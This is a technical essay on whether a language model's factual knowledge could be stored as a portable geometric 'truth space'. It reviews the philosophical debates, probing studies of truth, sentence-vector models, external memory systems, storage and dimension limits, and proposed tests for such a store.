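In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought needs representations with parts and a structure. Anyone who can think that Ann sued Bob can also think that Bob sued Ann. This is easy to explain if both thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement, and if thinking follows rules that apply to the arrangement. A network that only associates whole patterns with one another could be capable of the first thought but not the second. And if a network did have such parts and rules, they argued, it would just implement a symbolic system.

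Smolensky's work on tensor products began as a response to this argument. It shows that a network can have roles and fillers without keeping them in separate places. In the table for "Ann sued Bob", for example, no number belongs to Ann alone. Smolensky wants networks to process the whole pattern in parallel, satisfying many soft constraints at once. He treats the symbolic description as a useful account of the information they process, but he rejects the idea that networks should merely implement symbolic systems, because the result would be just as brittle.

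A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can answer that tensor products let a network represent both lawsuits but don't guarantee that it will. Someone could build a network that binds Ann to the role of plaintiff but never to the role of defendant. The binding experiments offer an empirical reply. Nobody designed the tags into these models, but Feng and Steinhardt found them in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families. This reply covers only facts in the prompt, and the reversal curse suggests that models are much less systematic with facts learned in training.

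Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is less strict about what structure is needed. He wants to interpret AI systems through propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting that something is the case, and holds that a system can have these without a "language of thought". He also includes map-like representations, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings, because they can be right or wrong.

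A truth space could therefore contain maps as well as sentence-like entries. Placing Lyon on a map would fix its distance and direction from every other city there. But an ordinary map can't show that Ann lives in either Lyon or Milan, because marking her in one city would rule out the other, and marking her in both would mean that she lives in both. Maps would therefore need extra notation to express much of what people know.

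### Negation, conditionals and quantifiers

Concepts and roles still don't determine what a sentence claims. Chalmers gives the example of "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans", which both activate the same two concepts. Negation reverses the truth value, and as the four statements about Paris showed, a linear probe can't read the result unless the model has computed it. What the negation applies to also matters, since "It rained and it didn't snow" and "It didn't rain and it snowed" contain the same words but negate different clauses.

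To represent a conditional, a store has to hold both of its parts without marking either as true. "If Ann sued Bob, Carl resigned" doesn't claim that Ann sued or that Carl resigned, and it differs from "If Carl resigned, Ann sued Bob". In Smolensky's scheme, adding the vectors for the two parts would mean that both are true, so a store needs a different operation for "if" than for "and".

A truth space could not feasibly store every combination of propositions in advance. There are 2^n ways for n basic propositions to be true or false, so there are 2^(2^n) combinations of them that differ in meaning. Two propositions give 16 combinations, and five give about 4.3 billion.

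There is a geometry in which logic works exactly. Let p be "Ann sued Bob" and q be "Carl resigned". Both can be true, or only p, or only q, or neither. If a vector has one number for each of these four cases, in that order, and the number is 1 where the proposition is true, we get:

| Proposition | Vector | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 1, 0, 0) | – |
| q | (1, 0, 1, 0) | – |
| not p | (0, 0, 1, 1) | subtract each number in p from 1 |
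| p and q | (1, 0, 0, 0) | multiply matching numbers |
| if p then q | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1 − p(1 − q), number by number |

(The last row uses the logician's "if", which is false only when p is true and q is false. Everyday conditionals often mean more.) The positions are useful only together with the operations. They also take a huge amount of storage, because 40 basic propositions would require vectors with about 1.1 trillion numbers.

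Quantifiers such as "every" and "some" add a further problem. "Every client has a lawyer" and "There is a lawyer whom every client has" use the same concepts, but if two clients have different lawyers, only the first sentence is true. In logical notation, the difference lies in the order of the quantifiers:

∀x ∃y Has(x, y) and ∃y ∀x Has(x, y)

where x ranges over clients and y over lawyers. A list of facts about individual clients isn't enough to establish either sentence, because the list doesn't show that it includes every client. The store would need the additional fact that there are no others.

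The experiments on truth directions cover only a small part of this, since they tested negation, "and" and counting, but not conditionals or nested quantifiers.

### Time, place and fiction

"Joe Biden is the president of the United States" was true in 2024 and false in 2026. "It is raining" can be true in Paris and false in Lima at the same moment. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in the stories and false of the actual London. In each case the words and concepts stay the same, so truth depends on an index as well, which is the time, place or setting at which we evaluate the sentence. A store would have to record a value

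v(p, time, place, setting)

instead of a single value v(p).

Time needs particular care because a text and a question about it have different dates. If an article from 2022 contains "The company moved last year", the claim has to be stored with the year 2021, or a reader in 2026 will take it to mean 2025. A single entry with a start date and an end date can cover Biden's whole presidency, which is less wasteful than storing a separate fact for each day. Answering a question about a particular day then requires comparing dates.

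A truth direction can mark a statement as true without recording whether it is true in the real world or only in a story. A store that kept only the mark from Ying and colleagues' shared direction would list Frodo's journey among historical events. Stories had little effect on how Gemma represented the real facts, but that doesn't show that each fact has a readable label for the story it belongs to.

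### Truth status and confidence

A store also needs more than two truth values. "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" is presumably either true or false right now, but nobody knows which. If Ann never sued Bob, then on one common view "Ann has stopped suing Bob" is neither true nor false, because it presupposes that she did. Learning more could change a claim's label from "unknown" to "true" or "false", but not from "neither", which describes the claim itself rather than our evidence about it.

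Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested whether models represent a third status besides true and false. They define a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if the knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither otherwise. They used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, with and without "not". For the "neither" statements, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so that a model couldn't have learned anything about them.

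They compared several probes on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. Probes trained on all three classes did much better. The best one examined every token instead of only the last, and also transferred best between subjects. Steering along its direction for "true" favoured correct continuations over random ones by 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for a direction taken from the difference between the average true and false statements.

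The study's "neither" category means "unknown", so the study leaves open whether models represent failed presuppositions differently from unknown claims. The probe may not even detect what is unknown, because it could have learned to recognise unfamiliar names instead. A harder test would use real cities and medicines about which the model lacks a particular fact.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the directions for "true" and "false" aren't opposites, and conclude that the two lie in a space with more than one dimension. This partly follows from how they trained the probes. The probes for "true" and "false" each had to separate their own class of statements from both the other class and invented statements. If the averages of the three classes formed an equilateral triangle, the directions from its centre towards "true" and "false" would have a cosine of −0.5, rather than the −1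 of opposite directions, even though the line between the two averages could still separate true from false perfectly.

Confidence in a claim comes in degrees, and one number may not be enough to describe it. A probability of 0.5 suits a fair coin, whose odds we know, but it could also stand for a complete lack of evidence or for strong evidence on both sides. A truth space could distinguish these cases by recording the evidence for and against a claim separately.

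Existing probes' scores often can't serve as confidence levels. A score of 0.5 may mean the model is uncertain or the probe can't detect what the model represents. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad address this with conformal prediction, which uses additional labelled statements to return a set of possible labels instead of a score. The method can guarantee, for example, that the set contains the right label for 90% of new statements, provided they resemble the labelled ones. A set containing both "true" and "false" signals uncertainty. But the guarantee applies to the labels in the data, and the model's own confidence could differ from them.

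### Attitude and source

A system can represent a proposition with the right roles and index without believing it. "The server is off" can be a belief, a goal or a supposition, so Chalmers distinguishes a proposition from a system's attitude towards it. As a long-term aim, he proposes "thought logging", a tool that would record an AI system's most relevant beliefs, goals, probabilities and other attitudes over time.

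Existing methods fall well short of this. According to Chalmers, sparse autoencoders can list the active concepts, but the list doesn't show how they combine into propositions. Most probes need a separate classifier for every proposition and mainly detect attitudes that resemble belief. A model's written reasoning already consists of propositions, but it often doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Anyone extracting a truth space would also have to exclude the model's goals and mere suppositions.

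A truth space would also have to record where each claim came from. "The bank is solvent" deserves more confidence if it comes from an independent auditor than if it comes from the bank. Sources also help show whether several reports are independent evidence. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and each independent report in its favour multiplies those odds by four. Two such reports raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second report merely copies the first, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. A store that keeps only the final 94% lacks the information needed to correct it to 80% when someone discovers the copying.

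The experiments with Alice suggest that language models can represent who holds an opinion within a prompt. Tracing a fact in the weights back to the texts it was learned from would require much more. Different texts change the same weights during training, so this is difficult, though not necessarily impossible.

### Reference and identity

A truth space would need a rule for deciding when two vectors stand for the same thing. Without one, it could merge two women named Ann Smith and combine one's job with the other's address. It could also store one woman as two people, so that a query about where Ann Smith works might succeed while the same query about Ann Jones, her name before she married, fails. Within a single text, models seem to have part of such a rule, since Feng and colleagues found that different expressions for the same person share a binding vector.

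Internal rules can't fully settle what a system's states refer to, because of the externalism discussed in the dispute over grounding. Chalmers recalls Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet whose oceans hold a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there could have the same internal states as someone on Earth and still be thinking about a different substance. Chalmers suggests that an interpreter could consider a system's environment as well as its internal states. For a stored geometry, this would mean recording how its points got their meaning, such as which texts, measurements or people connected a vector with Ann. A database number would help distinguish the two Anns, but it would need such a connection too.

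### Revision and conflict

Suppose a store contains "Every board member lives in Spain" and "Ann is a board member", and then receives "Ann lives in Italy". Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. Logic alone doesn't determine which one to give up. A rule for choosing could compare confidence and sources, but only if the store has recorded them. The store also has to record which claims depend on which others. If someone had concluded that Ann votes in Spanish local elections because she lives in Spain, that conclusion loses its support when the store drops the claim that she lives there.

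A claim can also need replacing either because it stopped being true or because it was never true. When Kazakhstan renamed its capital, the claim giving the old name remained true of the earlier period, so a store should add an end date to it. If the old name had been a typing error, the store should remove the claim entirely. Overwriting a vector the same way in both cases would lose this distinction.

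There is only weak evidence that language models maintain a complete, current description of a situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about boxes whose contents change. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes at the final token couldn't reliably read the contents of all the boxes. The model might instead gather the relevant changes when asked about a particular box. That can work well, but the updated facts would then not all be stored at one point where someone could copy them.

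### Facts that a store has to compute

Some undisputed facts are too numerous to list. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and a short procedure can multiply any of them. Storing the distance between every two of 10,000 cities would take nearly 50 million entries, but a formula can calculate those distances to a good approximation from 20,000 coordinates. This is one of the best arguments for a geometric store, but the distances can't be calculated from the coordinates without the formula.

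A statement also has endlessly many logical consequences. "Ann sued Bob" implies that Ann or Carl sued Bob, that Ann or Dora sued Bob, and so on. The vectors with one number per possible case handle such consequences well but fail on arithmetic. Both 37 + 15 = 52 and 2 + 2 = 4 are true in every possible case, so they would have the same vector, all ones. That vector would mark every correct sum as true but wouldn't help anyone find the answer to a new one.

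One could also store the procedure, for example as the text of a computer program. But something still has to run it, just as the three operations in the logical geometry had to act on the vectors. A truth space for answering questions about arithmetic, distance or inheritance law therefore consists of both data and a working process, so copying only the points leaves out part of the knowledge.

Even unlimited computing wouldn't complete the store. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide every mathematical statement. Many questions that a procedure can decide would still take far too long in practice, such as factoring some very large numbers. The store therefore has to allow "unknown" as an answer, even for facts that never change.

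The table sets these requirements against what the experiments have found, mostly in open models well behind the current frontier.

| Requirement | Example | Do models represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | "Ann sued Bob" and "Bob sued Ann" | Partly. Models bind people to attributes within a text, but the propositional probes can't read the direction of a relation. |
| Negation | "Ann sued Bob" and "Ann didn't sue Bob" | Yes for simple statements, although some models' answers ignore it. |
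| Conditionals and quantifiers | "Every client has a lawyer" and "There is a lawyer whom every client has" | Unclear. The experiments described here cover "and" and small counts, but not these. |
| Time and place | "Joe Biden is the president" in 2024 and in 2026 | Unclear. The experiments described here don't test it. |
| Fictional setting | Sherlock Holmes in the stories and in the actual London | Partly. Stories have little effect on a model's other claims, but one truth direction can cover both fact and fiction. |
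| Unknown and neither | An uncounted number of stars and a failed presupposition | Partly. Models have a distinct signal for invented names, which may only show unfamiliarity. |
| Confidence | A fair coin and a complete lack of evidence | Partly. Probes detect correctness, but many of their scores aren't calibrated. |
| Source | The bank's word and the auditor's | Within a prompt, probably. The experiments described here don't test it for facts from training. |
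| Reference | Two people called Ann | Partly. Names for one person share a tag within a text, but what ties a vector to the world is in dispute. |
| Revision | A capital's new name and a corrected typing error | Doubtful. Llama-3.1-70B didn't keep a complete updated state at the final token. |
| Computed facts | The product of two six-digit numbers | Not as stored points. Linear truth signals were already weak for sums with several steps. |

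## What a proposal to store the geometry would have to show

A proposal to store a model's geometry has to specify what goes into the file. It could be the hidden states for a set of inputs, the part of the model that produces hidden states, or a new space trained for the purpose.

### What would be in the file

A file of saved hidden states covers only the inputs already run through the model. With a million entities and 1,000 relations, there are 10^15 possible statements of the form "A has relation R to B." Nearly all are false, but a geometry that marks statements as false needs positions for them too. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 8,192 bytes, so storing one per statement would take about 8 million terabytes.

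A smaller file could hold one vector per entity, but it would also need a map for each relation, because the vectors alone don't determine the maps. Interpolating between stored vectors can't fill in missing ones, except for ordered concepts. A point on the curve between the vectors for two ages may represent a third age, but there is no reason to expect a point between the vectors for Paris and Lyon to represent a third city.

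The part of the model that produces hidden states covers every input, but it is most of the model. In a 32-layer model, a hidden state halfway up depends on the token table and the first 16 layers, and the other 16 turn it into an answer. Keeping only the middle layers and training new first and last layers for another language might work, but the stored object would then be a set of weights that has to be run. Judging by the circuits that Hanna and colleagues found, those weights would also include much of the old model's grammar.

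A new space has the advantage that its designers can train it to ignore wording. It needs an encoder that turns sentences into points and a decoder that turns points back into sentences, and working systems of this kind already exist.

### Sentences as points

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Large Concept Model (LCM), a language model that predicts whole sentences as vectors and never handles words. It works in SONAR, an existing vector space whose encoder compresses each sentence into a single vector. SONAR's decoder learned to produce translations from that vector alone, so the vector has to contain the sentence's meaning. The LCM uses the vectors of the sentences so far to predict the next one, which the decoder can write out in any of 200 languages. The encoder and decoder stay fixed while the LCM trains.

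Predicting a sentence as a point causes a problem that predicting words doesn't. The simplest version of the LCM minimised the squared distance

‖x̂ − x‖²

between the predicted vector x̂ and the actual next vector x. If a text could continue in two equally likely ways, the best prediction is the midpoint between them, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. After training on stories, this version scored 0.48 out of 1 on an automatic measure of coherence. Two versions that used diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it step by step, scored 0.94 and 0.97 because they could settle on one continuation. An ordinary language model of similar size, trained on the same data, scored 0.98.

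The largest LCM had 7 billion weights. Its summaries of news articles shared slightly more wording with human-written summaries than Llama 3.1 8B's did (36.5 compared with 35.0 on a common overlap score). But on an automatic score for how well a summary covers the main ideas, the LCM got 0.46 and Llama got 0.69. That score may be biased towards text by ordinary language models, since the human-written summaries got only 0.59. Llama also had higher overlap scores on long documents (37.7 compared with 26.9 for the shortest summaries). The LCM therefore shows that a model can work on sentence vectors, but not that doing so improves the results.

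Some points in the space are also fragile. Barrault and colleagues found that adding a little noise to a sentence's vector sometimes destroyed the meaning of the decoded text. The most fragile 5% of vectors typically came from links, references, identifiers and numbers, many of which a store of facts would have to reproduce exactly. Training the decoder on noisy vectors raised its score for reproducing a sentence from its vector from 75.7 to 87.5 out of 100 on ordinary web text.

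SONAR separates content from language much better than an ordinary model's hidden states, but it isn't a store of facts. It must have a point for "Paris is the capital of Italy" as well as for the true sentence, because a translator must be able to translate false sentences. Any knowledge the LCM has about Paris is in its own 7 billion weights, which determine the next point.

Later systems kept the space but changed the training or the inputs. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) still predicts sentence vectors, but during training it passes each prediction through the fixed decoder and scores the words that come out. This removes the need for diffusion but makes the training depend on wording again. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* (Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk, 2026) maps the output of an existing vision encoder into the space, extending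 it to images and video.

In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) built a successor to SONAR that covers 4,200 language varieties. To add a language, they train an encoder to place each sentence where its translation already lies. Unlike vec2vec, this requires translated pairs. They also trained a language model, Spectrum, to work from these vectors, using only English text. Spectrum scored 61% on XBelebele, a multilingual reading test, although other languages had entered its training only through the encoder.

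Spectrum is the closest existing example of giving a system a new language interface, because a text in a new language can use the same space and model. However, a reading test supplies the passage that contains the answer. A good score requires the vectors to preserve the passage's content, but the space needn't contain any facts of its own.

### Facts in an external store

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start. (Later papers call this kind of model a "limited memory" model.) An annotating model extracted 54.6 million facts from a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. Each fact had an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, date of birth and 15 August 1769. The new model then trained on the same text with database queries added. It learned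 to write the queries, but the values didn't count towards its training loss, so training did little to make it memorise them.

To look up a fact, the trained model writes a query naming the entity and the relation, and the database returns the value for the most similar entry. In biographies written by a model of this kind with 382 million weights, a reference source supported 31.9% of the claims, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for LLaMA-2-7B. The gain was smaller on statements missing their final fact, from 52.0% to 58.1%.

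This separates facts from weights, but it doesn't store the facts as a geometry. The entries are English words, and the vectors only match a query with an entry when the wording differs slightly.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses vectors as the addresses of stored facts. When the model reaches a fact, it produces a marker, and its final-layer hidden state at the marker becomes the query. The store compares the query with every entry's key and returns the text of the entry whose key is nearest. The keys are also hidden states, which the same model produced at the corresponding places in its training texts.

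To make the keys depend on content, the researchers paired each fact with a question that it answers. Let f_i be the hidden state just before the i-th fact in a document and q_i the hidden state at the end of its question, both scaled to length 1. Training reduces

−log [exp(f_i · q_i / τ) / Σ_k exp(f_i · q_k / τ)]

where k runs over all the questions in the current batch and τ is 0.07. (A second term does the same from the questions to the facts.) The quantity is small when f_i is closer to its own question than to the others. If the similarity is 0.9 for the right question and 0.5 for a single wrong one, the right one gets 99.7% of the weight. Since the document and the question express the same request in different words, this pushes the geometry towards the independence from phrasing that the second claim requires.

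A model with 360 million weights and a store of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia correctly answered 21.2% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. An ordinary model with the same design answered 0.3% correctly. Searching the store with the model's hidden states worked better than having the model write out a question, so the geometry was useful for finding facts. When the model failed on questions about little-known entities, it was usually because it had retrieved the wrong entry.

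But the store returns text copied word for word from a document. The geometry is an index to a collection of English phrases, and it works for only one model, because another model's hidden states wouldn't match the keys. Feldman and colleagues say that adapting the index after the same model is trained further is an unsolved problem. Someone with the original texts could rebuild the index, but the keys are unreadable without those texts.

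### Memory addressed by word sequences

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, present a memory whose entries are vectors instead of text. Their system, Engram, comes from Peking University and the company DeepSeek. At each position, it does the following:

1. It replaces the latest tokens with standard forms, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token.
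2. A fixed formula converts the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers in several large tables.
3. The rows, joined into one vector e, pass through a gate that depends on the current hidden state h.
4. The model adds the result to its hidden state.

Apart from some rescaling, the gate is

α = σ(h · W_K e / √d)

where W_K is a learned matrix, d is the number of dimensions and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context, α is close to 0 and the vector has little effect.

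Engram's addresses depend entirely on wording. "Capital of France" and "capitale de la France" lead to different rows, as do "Princess of Wales" and "Princess Diana". The hidden state can suppress a row through the gate, but it can't change which row is retrieved. *Memory Grafting* (2026), a follow-up, describes the same roles for the formula and the gate. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026), a more recent study of such tables, notes that retrieval takes little compute because the addresses come directly from the input tokens, so the model never has to search the table.

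Cheng and colleagues compared an Engram model with an ordinary model of the same size, 26.7 billion weights. The Engram model used 5.7 billion of its weights for its tables. Engram raised the score on MMLU from 57.4 to 60.4 and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 50.9 to 55.9. On TriviaQA, which mainly tests recall, the score rose only from 48.8 to 50.7. They attribute these results to the early layers no longer having to assemble names and common phrases from their parts. In support, they found that the hidden states at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the ordinary model.

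When the researchers switched the tables off after training, the model kept 29% of its TriviaQA score but 93% of its score on a Chinese reading test. They conclude that the tables are the main store of the model's factual knowledge. That may be too strong, because the model was never trained to work without them. If a table only helps the model recognise "Alexander the Great", switching it off would also block facts about Alexander stored in other weights. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch with training but consider the test informative for pure recall.

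The LCM's sentence vectors depend least on wording, but they aren't a store of facts. The systems that do store something separately either store it as words or use words to find it. None of them stores facts as positions that a different model could read without the original texts.

### A storage budget

Suppose that the store has to cover a million entities, 1,000 relations and a billion true facts. In an explicit list, each fact needs 20 bits for the first entity, 10 for the relation and 20 for the second entity, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million and 2¹⁰ slightly more than 1,000. At 50 bits each, a billion facts take about 6.3 GB. The table compares this with vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each:

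| What the file contains | Size |
|---|---|
| One vector per entity | 8.2 GB |
| One full matrix per relation | 33.6 GB |
| One vector per true fact | 8.2 TB |
| A list of all the facts | 6.3 GB |

The entity vectors alone are larger than the complete list. If the relations need full matrices like those of Hernandez and colleagues, the matrices take four times as much space as the vectors. Compression can greatly reduce the space needed, as Christ and colleagues showed for 47 relations. At two bits per number, the entity vectors would take about 1 GB. But *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* points out that errors in retrieved vectors can carry through to a model's predictions, so someone would have to check that the facts can still be retrieved correctly after compression.

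The list is also compact compared with a model's weights. Its order doesn't matter, so in principle a billion facts need only about 21 bits each. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) estimates that a well-trained model stores about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2025) estimates the total capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per weight. At these rates, a billion facts would fill between 6 and 11 billion weights, which take up 12 to 21 GB at 16 bits each. This comparison somewhat overstates the list's advantage, because the weights also enable the model to use language.

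Vector keys take up a lot of space even when compressed. Feldman and colleagues' largest store had 2.2 billion entries, and they compressed each key to 96 short codes. If a code takes one byte, as is usual, the keys take up about 211 GB, and each key needs 15 times as much space as a fact in the explicit list. These figures exclude the text that the entries return.

All of these files except the one with a vector per fact would fit on an ordinary disk, so size alone doesn't rule out a geometric store, but saving space is a poor reason to build one. It would be worth building only if the vectors could do something the list can't, such as match a question to a fact stated in different words or suggest facts that nobody entered.

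### How many dimensions a lookup needs

A vector store usually scores each entry by taking the dot product of its vector e with a query vector q, and returns the entries with the highest q · e. The number of dimensions limits which combinations of entries can score highest. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) derives this limit from a table with a row for each query, a column for each entry and the score in each cell. With d-dimensional vectors, the table's rank (the number of linearly independent rows) can't exceed d. The minimum dimension needed to retrieve the right entries for every query is therefore the smallest rank of any table that scores every right entry above every wrong one in each row.

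This minimum can be surprisingly small. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) cites a result from 1985 which implies that if every query has at most k right entries, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, however many entries there are. For queries with one right answer, three dimensions suffice. To see how, we can number the entries and give entry x the vector (1, x, x²). A query for entry 5 can then be (−24.5, 10, −1), which gives the score

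−24.5 + 10x − x² = 0.5 − (x − 5)²

This is 0.5 for entry 5, −0.5 for entries 4 and 6, and lower for all the others.

The example has two weaknesses that matter for a truth space. With a million entries, the third coordinate reaches a trillion, and telling neighbouring entries apart takes far more than 16 bits of precision. More importantly, whoever wrote the query already knew the answer was entry 5. If the query is "the capital of France", the encoder has to turn those words into the number of the entry for Paris, so the fact is stored in the encoder, not in the positions.

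*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) applies the same result to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. If each question, such as "Which cities are in France?", has at most c right answers, vectors with 2c + 1 dimensions can represent all the answers correctly. The paper leaves open whether training would find such vectors efficiently.

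The requirement grows once the right entries must beat the wrong ones by a margin m, roughly a minimum difference in score between vectors of fixed length. For a store of n entries that has to return any possible set of k of them, *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* gives the bound

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/m)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. With a million entries and a margin of 0.1, sets of two need at least 12 dimensions, sets of 100 at least 425, and sets of 1,000 at least 3,296. A store with 4,096 dimensions therefore has no obvious problem with questions that have a few answers, but may have one with long lists, such as all the towns in France. These figures are only minimums. On the other hand, no real user asks for every possible set, so practical stores may need fewer dimensions. An explicit list has no such limit, because a program can go through it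 and pick out every matching fact.

### Tests for a stored geometry

The most useful tests would use invented people and places, as the experiments on the reversal curse did with Daphne Barrington. Researchers would train a source model on the invented facts, extract the store, and connect it to a decoder that has never seen them. Each test needs a condition for passing and a control that excludes an easier explanation:

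| Test | Pass condition | Control |
|---|---|---|
| New language | A decoder for a language that the source model never saw gives the right facts about people who weren't in the decoder's training examples. | The same decoder fails when the researchers shuffle the vectors among the people. |
| Paraphrase and reversal | Different wordings get the same answer, and the film leads to the director as reliably as the director leads to the film. | Questions with nearly the same words but different content get different answers. |
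| Negation and roles | If only Ann sued, "Ann sued Bob" and "Bob didn't sue Ann" come out true, and "Bob sued Ann" and "Ann didn't sue Bob" come out false. | Every name occurs equally often in each role, so the names alone don't help. |
| Facts not used in the extraction | The store yields facts that the source model knew but that no extraction prompt stated. | The same extraction from a model that never learned these facts yields only guesses. |
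| One edit | Facts that depend on the edited one change too. | Facts about the same person that don't depend on it stay the same. |
| Ignorant decoder | The decoder gives the answers in the store, even after the researchers replace them with false ones. | With an empty store, the decoder does no better than guessing. |
| Equal size | The store answers more questions than a text index or a knowledge graph of the same size. | All three come from the same texts and use decoders of the same size. |

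The test on facts not used in the extraction is the most direct check of whether the knowledge is in the geometry. If every fact retrieved from the store was already in the prompts used to build it, the researchers have only stored those prompts in a less readable form. The relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues meet part of this condition because they work for new subjects, but those subjects' hidden states came from the running model, and the test would have to use saved vectors.

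It is harder than it seems to show that a decoder's own weights don't contain the facts. When Feldman and colleagues prevented their 360-million-weight model from using its store, its SimpleQA score dropped from 21.2% to 0.7%. The answers therefore came from the store, but this doesn't show that training had kept the facts out of the weights, because an ordinary model of that size scored only 0.3%. Completing factual statements is a better test, since the ordinary model got 46.3% of them right. Feldman and colleagues' model got 27.4% without its store, so it had apparently memorised less, though still a good deal. In biographies, however, 18.7% of its claims were supported without the store, compared with 10.0% of the ordinary model's.

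Replacing true entries with false ones would be a more decisive test than removing the store. If the store lists Rome as the capital of France and the decoder answers "Rome", the answer can't have come from what the decoder learned about Paris. Removing the store may also disrupt a model that was trained with it, as may have happened with Engram.

Explicit stores make facts easy to edit but don't update other facts that depend on them. Feldman and colleagues deleted the entries about a group of invented authors. Without further training, their model became statistically indistinguishable from one that had never learned about those authors when tested on questions about them. But the researchers knew exactly which entries to delete. A real fact might appear in thousands of documents, and each copy would have its own entry.

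Changing a fact is harder than deleting one. If Ann moves from a company in Lima to one in Oslo, the city where she works should change, but her place of birth shouldn't. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such consequences with about 5,000 edits. Methods that change a model's weights often failed to update the related facts, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. A geometry could have an advantage if moving the point that represents Ann changed all the facts that depend on her employer. But the same movement could easily change her place of birth too, so the test must include both facts that should change and facts that shouldn't.

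Existing studies come closest to making the comparison at equal size, but they don't complete it. Zhao and colleagues compared their database with a system that retrieves whole Wikipedia articles. The database did better on biographies (23.9% of claims supported, compared with 20.1%), and the articles did better on completing statements (75.8%, compared with 58.7%). The researchers don't say that the two stores were the same size. The model with the articles also appears to have been a standard GPT-2, trained on different data from the model with the database, because its scores without retrieval are identical to the published GPT-2's.

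A fair comparison has to count everything used to produce an answer. For a geometric store, this includes the vectors, the map for each relation, and the encoder that places the question in the space. For an explicit list, it includes the list, a program to search it, and some way to turn questions into queries. A million entity vectors occupy 8.2 GB, and a list of that size could hold 1.3 billion facts, so the geometric store would probably have to do better on questions whose answers nobody had entered.
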